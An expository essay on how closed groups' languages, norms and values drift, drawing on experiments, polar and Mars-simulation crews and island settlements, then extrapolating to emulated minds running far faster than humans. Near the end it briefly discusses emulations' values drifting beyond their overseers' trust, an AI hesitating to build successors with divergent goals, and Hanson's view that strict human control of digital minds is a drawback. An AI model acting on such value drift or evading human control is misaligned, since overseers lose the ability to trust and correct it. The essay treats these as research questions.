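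The participants already spoke a structured language and might have reproduced its structure. To check this, the researchers simulated learners whose only bias was a preference for simple languages. Again, learning alone led to one word for everything, communication alone led to a separate word for each meaning, and only the two together led to compositional languages. *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* later found that languages describing a continuous range of triangles also became structured when people both learned and used them.

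### Closed groups of four

Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari, in *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, thought that the closed pairs had faced too easy a task, because real speakers talk to several people about a growing range of subjects. They recruited 24 Dutch speakers and divided them into six groups of four, in which everyone played with each of the other three at least twice.

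The participants named shapes that moved across a screen in different directions. Each group first invented names for eight scenes, and the game then added three more per round until there were 23. The seven rounds of communication and a final test took about two hours in total.

All six groups kept the same members throughout, and their languages became more structured. Raviv and colleagues measured structure by checking whether similar scenes had similar names. The correlation reached about 0.6 in some groups, where 0 would mean no relationship. In one group's language, "hakima" stood for a particular shape, "hi" for up and "mwahp" for right, so "hakima-hi-mwahp" described that shape moving up and to the right. "Hakima" began as part of the name of a single scene, and the group gradually extended it to every scene with the same shape. The articles in Blythe and Croft's sample also developed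 from words with a narrower use.

The groups did not fully agree even in the final round, when two people's names for the same scene shared only about half their characters on average. But names for scenes introduced later changed less from one round to the next, presumably because people could build them from familiar parts.

Raviv and colleagues then combined these results with data from 18 more groups, 12 of which had eight members, bringing the total to 144 people. The additional groups played for twice as many rounds. Structure increased in this larger sample too, mostly in the first half, and then levelled off. The number of partners a person had met helped predict structure, but the number of scenes did not improve the prediction once the researchers accounted for partners.

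### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Design | New members | Partners per person | Things to name | First words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of pairs | A new pair each time | One | 12 throughout | Random | Structured |
| Closed pairs | None | One | 12 throughout | Random | Little change |
| Closed groups of four | None | Three | 8, rising to 23 | Invented by the group | Structured |

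A pair can manage with twelve unrelated words because both people were present for every use. In a group of four, half the conversations take place without you. A word that two others have agreed on may mean nothing to you unless you can work it out from words you already know. So people who have been in the group from the start are in much the same position as newcomers for at least part of the language.

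This probably explains most of the disagreement, but Raviv and colleagues did not test it directly. The numbers of partners, scenes and rounds all rose together early in the game, and no group had several partners but a fixed set of scenes. The finding that partners mattered more therefore comes from a statistical adjustment. Groups also started with words they had invented, which may have been easier to build on than random ones.

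Closed pairs also develop structure under some conditions. Raviv and colleagues mention a 2007 experiment in which 12 per cent of pairs did so with strings of consonants. In *Function shapes form*, a much larger study, Mankewitz and Hawkins asked 450 pairs to describe abstract shapes to each other in English. Two thirds of the pairs described 16 shapes made by combining four top halves with four bottom halves. Some of these pairs saw shapes that shared a half side by side on the screen, so naming one half was not enough to identify the target. Others saw the same halves just as often, but shapes that shared a half never appeared side by side.

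When pairs saw shapes with a half in common together, 89.7 per cent of a sample of their last-round descriptions mentioned both halves. When such shapes never appeared together, 69.2 per cent of the descriptions mentioned only one half. Two people talking about a fixed set of shapes could therefore develop a structured or an unstructured way of speaking without anyone new joining them, depending on what they had to tell apart.

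Mankewitz and Hawkins attribute the result from the groups of four to the growing set of meanings, although Raviv and colleagues' analysis points to the number of partners. Mankewitz and Hawkins's own experiment with closed pairs suggests that neither is strictly necessary. But its participants were choosing how much of English to use, which is easier than inventing a system. The experiment therefore shows that closed pairs adapt their habits to their needs, but it is only indirect evidence that they could create a new grammar.

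In Nicaraguan Sign Language, contact between signers seems to have been enough to start the language, and new learners then made it more regular. When deaf children in Nicaragua first came together at school, they had only the gestures that each had improvised at home. Raviv and colleagues note that everyone in this first cohort could combine signs into sentences, and that over a fifth used separate signs for how something moved and where it went. Kirby emphasises that this separation spread among later cohorts, who learned from the first.

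### When newcomers preserve a culture

Experiments with drawings produced the opposite result to Kirby's. *Cultural Evolution and Perpetuation of Arbitrary Communicative Conventions in Experimental Microsocieties* (Caldwell and Smith, 2012) describes how Garrod and colleagues asked people to draw the same concepts repeatedly for a partner. The drawings became so simple that outsiders had difficulty recognising them. When people passed drawings along a chain without interacting, the drawings did not become simpler. Fay and colleagues found that drawings also became simpler in closed groups of eight.

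Caldwell and Smith studied groups whose members interacted and were gradually replaced. In groups of four, one person drew colours with a black pen and the others guessed. After each round the most experienced member left and a newcomer joined, so by the fifth round none of the founders remained. The drawings still became simpler, and newcomers learned their meanings by watching. Experienced members of one group could not understand another group's drawings, although all the groups had received the same task. The groups diverged within a few rounds, and newcomers continued the divergence after the founders had left.

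*A simulation study exploring the role of cultural transmission in language evolution* (2010) separates the two roles more clearly. In its model, children learn from adults and from one another. Contact among the children speeds up agreement and introduces changes into the language, while learning from adults helps preserve the original language. Generations alive at the same time can understand each other, but the language still changes in the long run.

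The simulated children are new members, so the model does not show how an unchanging group of adults would behave. But it suggests that replacing members can slow change as well as cause it. Elders who have to teach newcomers keep the old forms in use, and newcomers who want to be understood have a reason to adopt them. A hundred emulated minds that never admitted anyone would miss the new ideas that newcomers bring, but they would also lack these reasons to keep to the old ways.

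### From words to norms and values

None of these studies measured norms or values, which differ from words because a word is useful only if other people understand it. Raviv and colleagues' participants had a strong reason to adjust their words, since they won points each time a partner guessed correctly. But somebody who disagrees with the rest of the group about euthanasia can still live and work with them. An encounter will therefore usually change a person's values less than it changes their vocabulary, which fits the panel surveys, where most attitudes barely moved over several years.

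Some norms resemble words in that they depend on shared expectations, such as who speaks first in a meeting, how long a guest should stay and what counts as an apology. A closed group could plausibly develop new customs of this kind as quickly as new expressions. The group would have less reason to change its views on whether promises bind or whether suffering matters, because people can coordinate a meeting or a meal without agreeing on them.

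Kirby's closed pairs suggest that a group without newcomers might accumulate exceptions to its rules. Newcomers have to infer the rules from the cases they see, which favours rules that follow from a general principle. Long-standing members can remember each case separately. A crew might let one person skip the washing-up on Sundays because of an injury that healed years ago, and nobody would need to justify the exception as long as everyone remembered how it began. A group of minds that never forgot and never had to explain its rules could end up with thousands of such exceptions. Its norms might then seem as arbitrary to an outsider as the drawings did to members of another chain, even if its members' values had hardly changed. This is a conjecture from experiments on invented words, and it would be wrong if the members found so many exceptions tiresome and replaced them with a rule.

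The experiments are also a poor guide to long-term pace. Raviv and colleagues' longest session lasted about five hours, and the languages changed most at the beginning, when people were still working out how to understand each other. Extending that early pace over a thousand years would greatly overstate the change. Once a language works, further change has to come from chance, new needs or new preferences, and five hours is too short to measure their effects.

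The best evidence that a group's values can change without new members is still the lasting change in American adults' views on gay rights. But those adults lived in an open society, whereas a closed group would have to come up with new arguments itself.

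## What isolated crews and settlements measure

Some groups have lived in isolation for months or decades, far longer than any laboratory game lasts. Crews at polar stations and in simulated spacecraft often have a fixed membership, while the membership of remote settlements changes through births and deaths.

Four cases allow a rough comparison. The crew of a British station spent the winter of 2018 together in Antarctica. In the Mars-500 experiment, six men simulated a 520-day flight to Mars. Mutineers from HMS Bounty settled on the Pacific island of Pitcairn in 1790 and stayed hidden until a ship found them in 1808. Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, has had settlers since 1816.

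| Case | People | Generations | Person-years lived | Encounters | Change observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic winter | 26 | 0 | 13 | 240,000 | Vowels became slightly more alike, and one moved forward in the mouth |
| Mars-500 | 6 | 0 | 8.5 | 160,000 | Four values gained or lost importance, and the crew relied less on mission control |
| Pitcairn, 1790–1808 | about 25 | 0.7 | 450 | 8 million | A mixed language began to form, and a violent settlement became a Christian one |
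| Tristan da Cunha, 1816–2026 | about 120 | 8 | 25,000 | 460 million | A distinct dialect of English |

The estimates assume that a generation lasts 25 years, that the Antarctic crew spent six months together, and that each person has 50 relevant encounters a day, as in the earlier calculations for a crew and a village. The average populations of the two islands are guesses, because both populations rose and fell sharply.

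Nobody counted encounters in any of these groups, so the encounter column is the person-years column multiplied by 18,250. The table therefore cannot separate the interaction view from the experience view. It also cannot give a pace of change per generation or per year lived, because vowel positions, questionnaire scores and whole languages have no common unit. The cases can still show whether any change happened when one of the possible causes was missing.

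### Vowels in an Antarctic winter

Harrington, Gubian and colleagues (2019), in *Phonetic change in an Antarctic winter*, recorded 11 of the 26 people at the station. Eight had grown up in England, and the others came from the United States, Germany and Iceland. The researchers first recorded them in September 2017, when the speakers had had very little contact with one another, and then four more times, about six weeks apart, between March and August 2018. In each session the speakers read 29 words aloud five times, including "flow", "food", "feud" and "coffee".

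By the later recordings, the group was pronouncing the vowel in "flow" further forward in the mouth. The group's average did not change reliably for the vowels in "food" and "feud" or the last vowel in "coffee". But the speakers whose "food" and "feud" vowels had been furthest from the average moved most towards it, with correlations of −0.82 and −0.84 between starting position and change. The correlation was −0.70 for "flow" and −0.65 for "coffee", which was too weak to pass the researchers' threshold. All the changes were tiny. According to Upworthy's *Fascinating study reveals the beginnings of an Antarctic accent*, Harrington told the BBC that they could be measured in the sound waves but not heard.

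Part of the convergence may be a statistical artefact. If a speaker's vowel happened to be unusual on the day of the first recording, later recordings would tend to be closer to the average even if their accent hadn't changed. Reading several words five times each reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. There was also no comparison group that stayed at home and read the same words at the same intervals.

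The researchers also used the first recordings to predict what would happen. Their computer model had 11 simulated speakers, each starting with up to five examples of every word from one real person. At each step, one simulated speaker produced a word and another heard it. If the word sounded like it had the right vowel, the listener stored it as a new example and discarded the least typical example of that word. After 5,000 steps, the vowels had settled and only fluctuated.

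The model correctly predicted that "flow" would move forward and "coffee" would hardly change, but it greatly overestimated the group's movement in "food" and "feud". It included nothing about friendship or prestige, so its partial success suggests that encounters alone can produce some of the early changes in an accent. It also predicted fairly well which individuals would change most, but the simulated speakers' changes depended almost entirely on how far they had started from the average (correlations of −0.92 to −0.99), so a model that moved everyone towards the middle would have done nearly as well.

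Comparing the simulation with the real crew gives a rough idea of how resistant real accents are to change. In 5,000 steps, each simulated speaker heard about 455 words, which would take about nine days at 50 encounters a day. The real crew's pronunciation of "food" and "feud" changed less than the simulated speakers' did, even over a whole winter. Real speakers have decades of stored speech rather than the model's five examples per word, so each encounter probably changes them far less. Harrington and colleagues caution that they cannot convert steps into days, and suggest that the model may show what much longer isolation would do.

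Two unusual speakers, the German and the American, strongly influenced the results. The German speaker was among those who changed most, perhaps because her English was improving with practice. The 11 volunteers also spent the winter with 15 people whom nobody recorded, so the average they moved towards may not have been the whole station's.

Even with these doubts, the study is evidence that a group's speech can start to change without new members replacing old ones. Harrington nevertheless expects replacement to matter for larger changes. Upworthy quotes him as saying a noticeable accent takes "a generational change". ZME Science reports his view that the accent would become more stable if the crew had children, but the winter's recordings cannot be used to test either claim.

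### Values during a simulated flight to Mars

In the Mars-500 simulated flight to Mars, six men aged 27 to 38 from Russia, western Europe and China spent 520 days in sealed modules in Moscow, from June 2010 to November 2011. For *Value diversity and crew relationships during a simulated space flight to Mars* (2015), Sandal and Bye gave them a monthly questionnaire about their values. Over the mission, the men attached less importance to tradition, stimulation (novelty and excitement) and benevolence (the welfare of the people around them), and more to self-direction (making their own choices).

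In a crew of six, one person can noticeably shift such averages. If one man's score changes by three points on a six-point scale and the others' scores stay the same, the crew's average changes by half a point.

Unlike the Antarctic vowels, these values did not converge. The men increasingly blamed tension on differences over benevolence, and Sandal and Bye conclude that the crew became less cohesive. In *Personal values and crew compatibility*, Sandal, Bye and van de Vijver also found no convergence of values in an earlier 105-day crew. This fits the expectation that encounters change speech more readily than values, so members of a closed group can interact often without their values becoming more alike.

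It is also unclear whether the changes lasted. Sandal and Smith (2026), in *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions*, gave a similar questionnaire to 12 astronauts who spent four to seven months in orbit. Benevolence became less important to them until about the middle of the mission and then recovered. Pleasure and power became more important and then less so. Power still ranked higher shortly after their return than before they left, but their other values looked much the same, as we would expect if values are settled dispositions.

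Values changed differently in other crews. *Personal value diversity in confinement and isolation* (Ma, Sandal and colleagues) reports that benevolence became more important and power less so during a 180-day Chinese experiment. *Individual Traits, Personal Values, and Conflict Resolution in an Isolated, Confined, Extreme* (Corneliussen, Leon and colleagues, 2017) covers ten Danish soldiers at stations in Greenland, where about half the personnel changed each year. The soldiers' ranking of values stayed much the same, but power became more important to them. Isolation therefore has no single effect on values, and the Mars-500 results cannot be generalized to other crews.

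### The crew and mission control

The Mars-500 crew's relations with mission control look more like two groups diverging. *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions* (Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues, 2021) reports that the crew gradually told mission control less about its needs and problems, and made more decisions based on its own knowledge, values and goals. Space psychologists call this detachment. The researchers saw it again in a 120-day experiment, in which a crew of three women and three men had 320 phone conversations with mission control in the first ten days and 34 in the last ten.

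Much of this may have been learning. Supolkina and colleagues point out that both crews got better at running their facilities and so needed less advice. Needing less advice doesn't necessarily mean that a crew's culture has changed.

Hostility is a weaker explanation. In weekly questionnaires, the Mars-500 crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and 8 among themselves, as Basner, Dinges and colleagues found in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (2014). But conflicts with mission control were about half as common after the simulated Mars landing as before it, so the crew quarrelled with mission control less as it became more independent. Two of the six men accounted for 85 per cent of all reported conflicts, and the other four might have described the relationship quite differently.

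### Two island settlements

Nine mutineers landed on Pitcairn in 1790 with six Tahitian men, eleven women and a baby. Disputes over women, made worse by home-distilled alcohol, led to the deaths of most of the men within a few years. By 1808, John Adams was the only one left of the fifteen men who had landed, and most of the islanders were children or teenagers born there. The group's membership had changed far more in those eighteen years than would be expected in less than a generation.

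The islanders' speech combined English and Tahitian. Nobody recorded it in 1808, so linguists must infer its early form from the speech of later descendants, who had considerable contact with other English speakers. Baker and Mühlhäusler (2013) list 50 items in the language that may go back to a single mutineer, Edward Young, who was born on St Kitts in the Caribbean. One is a word for "thin" that no other mutineer is likely to have brought.

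This is a founder effect, the lasting influence of whoever happened to be present when a group began. Suppose people were equally likely to copy any of the nine mutineers. An expression that only Young used would then have had about a one in nine chance of surviving, so he would have had to bring about 450 such expressions for 50 to survive. Once only Young and Adams were left, the chance would have been one in two, and about 100 expressions would have been enough. Young also taught the island's children, which gave him more than an equal share of influence. Deaths, births and unequal contact could all have contributed to the same 50 items.

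The change in norms had a clearer cause. Young had taught Adams to read using the ship's Bible, and Adams brought up the children as Christians. This reform was deliberate, and it was easier because almost nobody of Adams's generation was left to oppose it. It is good evidence that replacement can help a reform succeed, but not evidence of drift in the strict sense.

When the British garrison left Tristan da Cunha, Corporal William Glass and his family stayed behind. Sailors joined them, as did women from Saint Helena and the Cape Colony. Their descendants speak a recognisable dialect of English. Some of its features are older than the settlement, such as "we was", which is common in British regional dialects that founders could have brought with them. Others, such as "used to went", seem to have arisen on the island. Only the new features count as change since 1816, and the islanders have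 had about eight generations, 25,000 person-years and hundreds of millions of encounters to produce them.

Tristan had more opportunity to change than early Pitcairn by every measure in the table. Yet the Pitcairn settlers and their children seem to have altered their speech more in 18 years than the people of Tristan did in two centuries. This is probably because Pitcairn's adults spoke two unrelated languages and immediately needed a way to communicate, while most of Tristan's founders already shared some form of English. The amount of replacement, contact or lived time alone is therefore not a good predictor of change, and each of the three views must also account for how much the founders differed and how urgently they needed to agree.

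### Other causes of change in isolated groups

Isolation changes people's lives in many ways besides cutting them off, and in the crews the most obvious is stress. One Mars-500 crew member reported symptoms of depression in 93 per cent of the weeks, and another developed lasting insomnia. These two also reported most of the conflicts. The Psychologist describes research on 30 astronauts and cosmonauts which found that crews tend to direct negative feelings at mission control. Someone who finds confinement hard may also value other people's company less for a while, without having adopted a new norm. Sandal and Smith mention one simulation in which pleasure became more important to the crew as they grew dissatisfied with the food.

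Crews also know when they will go home. The Mars-500 men moved around less and less for most of the mission, but their activity rose sharply at the end. People who expect to return may put up with customs and institutions they dislike, avoid arguments that would take years to settle, and keep up the habits they will need at home. Settlers who expect to stay for life have less reason to do any of this and more reason to reform their institutions, so crews may show less lasting change than settlers would in the same time.

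Selection could affect the results in either direction. Space agencies choose people who cope well and get along with others, and the Mars-500 crew trained together before their isolation began. Such people may adjust to one another unusually quickly, or they may have little adjusting left to do. The Antarctic volunteers also knew that the researchers were looking for changes in their speech. Selection worked differently for the Bounty mutineers, whose group formed through a rebellion.

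Few of these groups were completely cut off. The Mars-500 crew exchanged messages with controllers throughout, with a delay for most of the mission, and Tristan received settlers and visiting ships. In 1961 a volcanic eruption forced everyone on Tristan to move to England, and most returned two years later. Outside contact can slow divergence by keeping old habits in use, or speed up change by bringing in new ones. Pitcairn before 1808 was the most isolated of the four, but it also had the most violent turnover.

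Researchers and journalists are more likely to report a group that changes than one that stays the same. The Antarctic study covers one winter at one station, and it became news because it seemed to reveal a new accent. Many other crews have spent winters together without anyone measuring their vowels. Pitcairn is famous for the mutiny, not for being a typical small settlement. These cases can show that change is possible, but averaging them would probably exaggerate how fast isolated groups usually change.

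### A crew study with different amounts of contact

The Mars-500 crew provided some of the measurements needed to separate encounters from lived time. On two days a week, the men carried sensors that detected one another within about five metres. *Wireless Monitoring of Changes in Crew Relations during Long-Duration Mission Simulation* (Johannes, Sitev and colleagues, 2015) reports how long each of the crew's 15 pairs spent together. Time together fell moderately over the mission, so total contact grew slightly more slowly than lived time.

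The men chose their own company, so even if pairs who spent more time together also became more alike, that would not show that contact caused the change. Johannes and colleagues found that, on some days, free time spent together was linked to whom the men would choose for a holiday or another mission. If two similar people seek each other out, their similarity causes the contact. To test whether contact makes people more alike, researchers would have to decide how much contact each crew has.

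One possible design would randomly assign many six-person crews to three conditions: 90 days together with ordinary contact (about 50 encounters per person per day), 180 days at the same rate, or 180 days at half that rate. The table shows how much change each view predicts relative to the 90-day crews, assuming that change accumulates steadily in one direction.

| Condition | Encounters per person | Days lived | Interaction view | Experience view |
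|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days, full contact | 4,500 | 90 | 1 | 1 |
| 180 days, half contact | 4,500 | 180 | 1 | 2 |
| 180 days, full contact | 9,000 | 180 | 2 | 2 |

The crews with half contact are the important test because they have as many encounters as the 90-day crews but as much lived time as the other 180-day crews. Under each view, they should resemble a different group. If the change is random drift, doubling the encounters or the lived time would increase the typical distance from the starting point by only about 40 per cent, so researchers would need many crews to detect the difference.

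Staggered shifts could reduce contact without dividing the crew permanently. Two of the Mars-500 men developed unusual sleeping patterns that put them out of step with their colleagues for about a fifth of the mission, so such a schedule is at least feasible. All crews would need equally varied work, or the low-contact crews would also have less new experience. Sensors would have to run every day and record how often people spoke, because two people can sit within five metres of each other all evening without talking.

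The researchers should measure how far each crew member has moved from their own starting point as well as the crew's average, because individual changes can cancel out in the average. They should also test vowels, invented customs and values separately, since the pace of change might depend on the number of encounters for a greeting but on lived time for an opinion about promises. A comparison group at home would show how much people's answers change anyway, and retesting the crews six months after they return would show which changes last.

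Loneliness would still be a confound, because halving people's contact also changes their daily experience, and loneliness alone might change a person. If the half-contact crews changed as much as the full-contact crews over 180 days, the researchers would have to check whether the loneliest members had changed most before attributing the result to lived time.

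## What a thousandfold speed-up multiplies and what it leaves unchanged

The proposed crew study would vary how many encounters people have per subjective day. Speeding up emulated minds doesn't change that number but fits more subjective days into each calendar day. The table shows what one calendar year contains for a hundred minds running 1,000 times faster, if nobody joins or leaves. It assumes that each mind has 50 encounters with the others per subjective day and 50 with ordinary people per calendar day, since ordinary people cannot talk any faster.

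| Possible cause of change | In one calendar year | Equivalent in ordinary human life |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement of members | None | 0 years |
| Encounters within the group | 18 million per mind | 1,000 years |
| Encounters with ordinary people | 18,000 per mind | 1 year |
| Lived experience | 1,000 subjective years per mind | 1,000 years |
| Outside human events | One year of news | 1 year |

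Together the emulated minds live 100,000 person-years per calendar year. In about three months, they would pass the 25,000 person-years that the people of Tristan da Cunha have lived since 1816.

A speed-up also reduces the share of these minds' encounters that are with outsiders. At human speed, they would meet outsiders as often as they meet one another. At a factor of 1,000, only one encounter in a thousand is with an outsider, and a year of human news is spread over a thousand subjective years.

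### A crew of six at 1,000 times human speed

The earlier crew of six took about 1,200 days to settle on one practice by chance, with each encounter replacing 1 per cent (ε) of a person's stored experience. If ε is unchanged, the same crew running 1,000 times faster would settle in about 1.2 calendar days, although its members would still live through 3.3 years. The hundred minds would take 20 calendar days and a village of 200 would take 40. A change that happens about once in a thousand years at human speed, such as a new stage in the history of a language's articles, would happen about once a calendar year.

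These figures, in which drift runs a thousand times faster, assume that forgetting speeds up along with everything else. If memories still faded after two calendar days, each mind would remember its last 100,000 encounters instead of its last 100, so ε would fall to 0.001 per cent. The crew would then need about 3,300 calendar years to reach fixation, a thousand times longer than without the speed-up.

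In a faithful emulation, forgetting would normally speed up along with the rest of the mind. But its builders might give it a better memory than a human's, or it might keep searchable records of every conversation and consult them. Either would slow drift, because each new encounter would count for less against a larger store of old ones.

### Waiting for a reply

For a mind running 1,000 times faster than people, a ten-minute conversation with an ordinary person lasts about a week. The mind could slow down to human speed for the conversation, but the rest of its group would live through six weeks for every hour it did so. Written messages are easier, but a reply that takes a calendar day arrives after 1,000 subjective days, or 2.7 years. Someone who visited the group once a month would find that 83 years had passed for its members since the last visit.

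If contact per calendar year stays constant, a thousandfold speed-up cuts contact per subjective year by a factor of a thousand. A mind that has 50 outside encounters per calendar day has only one every 20 subjective days, so outside contact does less to limit divergence.

The interaction model can show how much this matters. Suppose that a fraction m of each member's encounters are with outsiders whose habits stay constant. When every member has one encounter, outsiders close about εm of the gap between the group's average and their own. Meanwhile, chance adds to the expected square of that gap at the rate derived earlier for a group of N members. Once the two effects balance, the expected squared gap is the following fraction of what it would eventually be in complete isolation:

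1/(1 + 2mN/ε)

For the hundred minds at human speed, with half their encounters outside the group, this fraction is about 1 in 10,000. When they run 1,000 times faster, it is about 1 in 21, so their seemingly negligible outside contact would still prevent most of the divergence that comes from chance. If each mind had only one outside encounter per calendar day instead of 50, the fraction would rise to about 70 per cent, and contact would no longer prevent most of that divergence.

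Outside contact is much less effective against changes that the group prefers. Suppose the minds like a new practice and outsiders never adopt it. For the practice to spread, its users must be more likely than others to be imitated, by a proportion greater than the ratio of outside to inside encounters. At human speed that ratio is 1, so users would have to be more than twice as likely to be imitated. At a speed-up of 1,000, just over 0.1 per cent more likely is enough. If they are 10 per cent more likely, about 99 per cent of the group ends up using the practice. A speed-up therefore gives a group much more freedom to follow its own preferences, even where outside contact still limits accidental change.

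More correspondents could make up for some of the lost contact. Each fast mind could read messages from a thousand people writing at normal speed, so with 100,000 correspondents, the hundred minds could read as much human language per subjective year as they would at human speed. But all of it would come from the same calendar year, with the same news and much the same opinions.

Having more human correspondents would not speed up the emulated minds' argument with any one of them. If a person takes a day to answer each message, ten exchanges last 27 subjective years for the minds. A dispute among the minds would usually end before an outsider's advice arrived. The minds might also give less weight to people who were always commenting on the distant past, which would further weaken outside influence.

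### Hanson's case for accepting faster change

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Robin Hanson expects nearly everything to change faster among digital minds, with an economy that might double every few months. He therefore compares drift and selection with those faster rates, and sees no reason for the natural rate of drift, relative to them, to be very different from ours. This assumes that digital minds inherit roughly our mix of reluctance to change and admiration for cultural activists.

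Hanson expects selection to become much stronger. People could create digital minds faster than the economy could grow, so wages would fall to subsistence unless regulation prevented it. Cultures with harmful norms could then fail through poverty, disease or war, as they did several centuries ago. The effect on variety is less clear, because cheap travel and communication favour a single world culture, but different groups might handle the transition differently.

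One reader suggests in reply that a virtual world could easily prevent poverty, disease and war. The objection is strongest for disease, since a mind with backups need not die of it. It is weaker for poverty, because a mind would still have to pay for its hardware, however cheap virtual food might be. Even so, Hanson's kind of selection works between cultures. If a single group loses no members, this selection can't act on it until the whole group fails. It may never act if an owner pays for the group's hardware whatever its norms.

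Hanson also expects humans to control digital minds strictly for a time, out of hostility and fear that their values will differ from ours. Such control could prevent digital minds from forming separate cultures. He sees that as a drawback, because it would leave both humans and digital minds with the cultural drift we already have. He would accept changes in digital minds' values similar in style and degree to those humans would have made anyway, even if they happen sooner.

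### Which clock to use

The opposing case measures change over the time that passes for people who are not sped up. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the online forum LessWrong, considers whether people could copy trusted individuals and run them faster during a crisis. It argues that even a perfect emulation might not stay trustworthy in such unusual circumstances. The people relying on the emulation would still live at human speed, so they would care how far its values had moved since they last had reason to trust it. Even if those values changed slowly per subjective year, they could move a long way over a thousand such years.

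Another reader's reply to Hanson attributes a similar concern to the digital minds themselves. If it is hard to align an AI's goals with its makers', the reader argues, the first superhuman AI should hesitate to build improved versions of itself, because it could not be sure they would share its goals. The reader uses this to argue against a rapid AI takeoff. But the AI would worry about how far its successors' goals were from its own, however much subjective time they had taken to change.

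Part of the disagreement is about which measure of time to use when calculating the rate of cultural change. Suppose the human economy doubles every 20 years, the emulated minds' economy doubles every three months, and the emulated minds run 1,000 times faster than human minds. Each doubling of their economy then takes 250 subjective years. The table compares the emulated minds' pace of cultural change with ours under two assumptions.

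| Assumption | Per economic doubling | Per subjective year | Per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| They change as much per doubling as we do | Same as ours | About one twelfth of ours | 80 times ours |
| They change as much per year lived as we do | 12.5 times ours | Same as ours | 1,000 times ours |

If Hanson's "similar" rate means similar relative to economic growth, the minds would find their culture very stable, while people outside would see 80 years' worth of change every year. But if the interaction or experience view is right and the pace per year lived is the same as ours, their culture would change much faster relative to the economy than ours does. Hanson's expectation about drift therefore needs some reason why cultural change should keep pace with growth. One possible reason is that new technology and new ways of earning a living drive most cultural change.

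Choosing between subjective and calendar time would not settle the dispute. When human values changed over a thousand years, the people who held the old values died long before the change was complete. After a speed-up, they would still be alive, sharing laws, property and perhaps hardware with minds a thousand years removed from them culturally. Hanson's comparison with the changes humans would have made anyway leaves out this coexistence. Subjective time seems the right measure for judging whether the fast minds can cope with their own pace of change, but calendar time is better for judging whether other people can still understand them, trust them and make agreements with them.

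### How fast an emulation could run

A thousandfold speed-up is far beyond what researchers can foresee for ordinary computing clusters. The 2026 memo estimates that emulations could run at up to about 5 times human speed. Each would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At the middle estimate of $40,000 an hour, a hundred emulations would cost about $35 billion a year.

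The chips must update every neuron once per tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, which limits how fast the emulation can run. At human speed, they have 100 microseconds for each update. At 5 times human speed they have 20. The calculation takes about 11 of those, and the chips have to exchange signals in the rest. At 10 times human speed they have only 10, which is too short for the calculation alone. Adding chips would shorten the calculation and cost more, but above about 100 times human speed, sending a signal across the network and back would use up all the time available for an update. These are rough estimates, because the AI model Claude, which helped write the memo, produced most of the detailed calculations in its appendices.

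A newer simulation, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), modelled 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. One hop across LineShine's network takes 1.07 microseconds, about ten times as long as a whole simulation step would last at a thousandfold speed-up. But real nerve signals also take time to travel, and in the simulation they arrive after about 76 steps on average, so the computers can send most of them well before they are due. The network is therefore less of an obstacle than the memo assumes, although some signals must still arrive within a single step, and sending signals early doesn't shorten the calculation itself.

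Existing human-scale brain simulations run much slower than people. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes a cerebellum simulation that ran 578 times slower than real time and a whole-brain simulation that ran 65 to 119 times slower. A mind running 100 times slower than people would receive a century of human news in each subjective year. Rather than losing outside correction, it would struggle to keep up with a culture that changed much faster than it did.

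A fivefold speed-up has much milder effects. A crew of six reaches fixation in about 240 calendar days, and a reply that takes a day arrives after five subjective days, about as long as a letter takes. One encounter in six is still with an outsider, so a practice that outsiders reject needs an advantage of about 20 per cent to spread. The hundred minds would take 200 calendar years to live a thousand subjective ones. If speeds stay near this level, isolation would require a decision to cut the group off or a lack of interest in outsiders.

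Other hardware might run emulations faster, but they need not all run at the same speed even then. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* why Hanson expects some emulated minds to live whole lifetimes while others begin a single thought. Doubling a mind's speed roughly doubles the computing power it needs but leaves its memory requirement about the same, so slowing down saves money until memory becomes the main cost. Hanson estimated from the relative prices of computing and memory that the slowest minds would run at about one ten-billionth of human speed. A mind running at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have lived for about a year.

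The total number of years a group lives is a poor guide to its drift unless the number of minds is also known. The computing power that runs 100 minds at 1,000 times human speed could instead run 100,000 minds at human speed, given enough extra memory. Both groups would live 100,000 person-years per calendar year. But with the same ε and the same number of encounters per lived day, the small fast group would reach fixation by chance in 20 calendar days, and the large slow one in about 55,000 years.

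Running emulated minds at a range of speeds could also restore some outside contact. Minds at 10 and 100 times human speed could pass on human news and opinions to those at 1,000, so that each group dealt mainly with neighbours ten times faster or slower than itself. The intermediate minds could answer questions sooner than people could, but their own cultures would be changing too, and the fastest minds would receive a version of human culture that had passed through two other cultures.

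### Frozen synapses and faulty learning rules

An emulation also has to learn as the original brain would, or its speed will be a poor guide to how quickly it changes. According to the memo, most current simulations and most estimates of feasibility leave the synapses frozen, meaning that neurons exchange signals but the strength of their connections stays fixed. Such a mind might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form lasting memories.

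Feng and colleagues' simulation, for example, leaves out changes in the synapses because biologists do not yet know enough to model them reliably across the whole brain. This lets their software save memory. Instead of storing each synapse, it can regenerate it from a random seed whenever a signal has to cross it, which works only if the synapse never changes. Learned changes would have to be stored, so adding learning would lose at least part of this saving.

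Frozen synapses would nearly stop cultural drift in a group with fixed members. In the interaction model, ε would be zero for any lasting effect, so no number of encounters would add up to a change. The experience view gives the same result, because a mind would be no different after a thousand years than after its first few minutes. The main exception is anything the minds write down. If each mind read the group's notes before adding to them, the notes could accumulate rules, errors and new expressions even though the minds never changed.

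Zanichelli and colleagues grade simulations by how long their learning lasts, from none to seconds, days and years. Cultural change in a stable group needs learning that lasts years, so simulations with only shorter-lived learning would not be enough. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models of synapses separately, and the most complete of these also let connections grow and disappear. Researchers have little data for checking such models over long periods, because the longest recordings of brain activity in any species cover less than a hundredth of the animal's lifespan.

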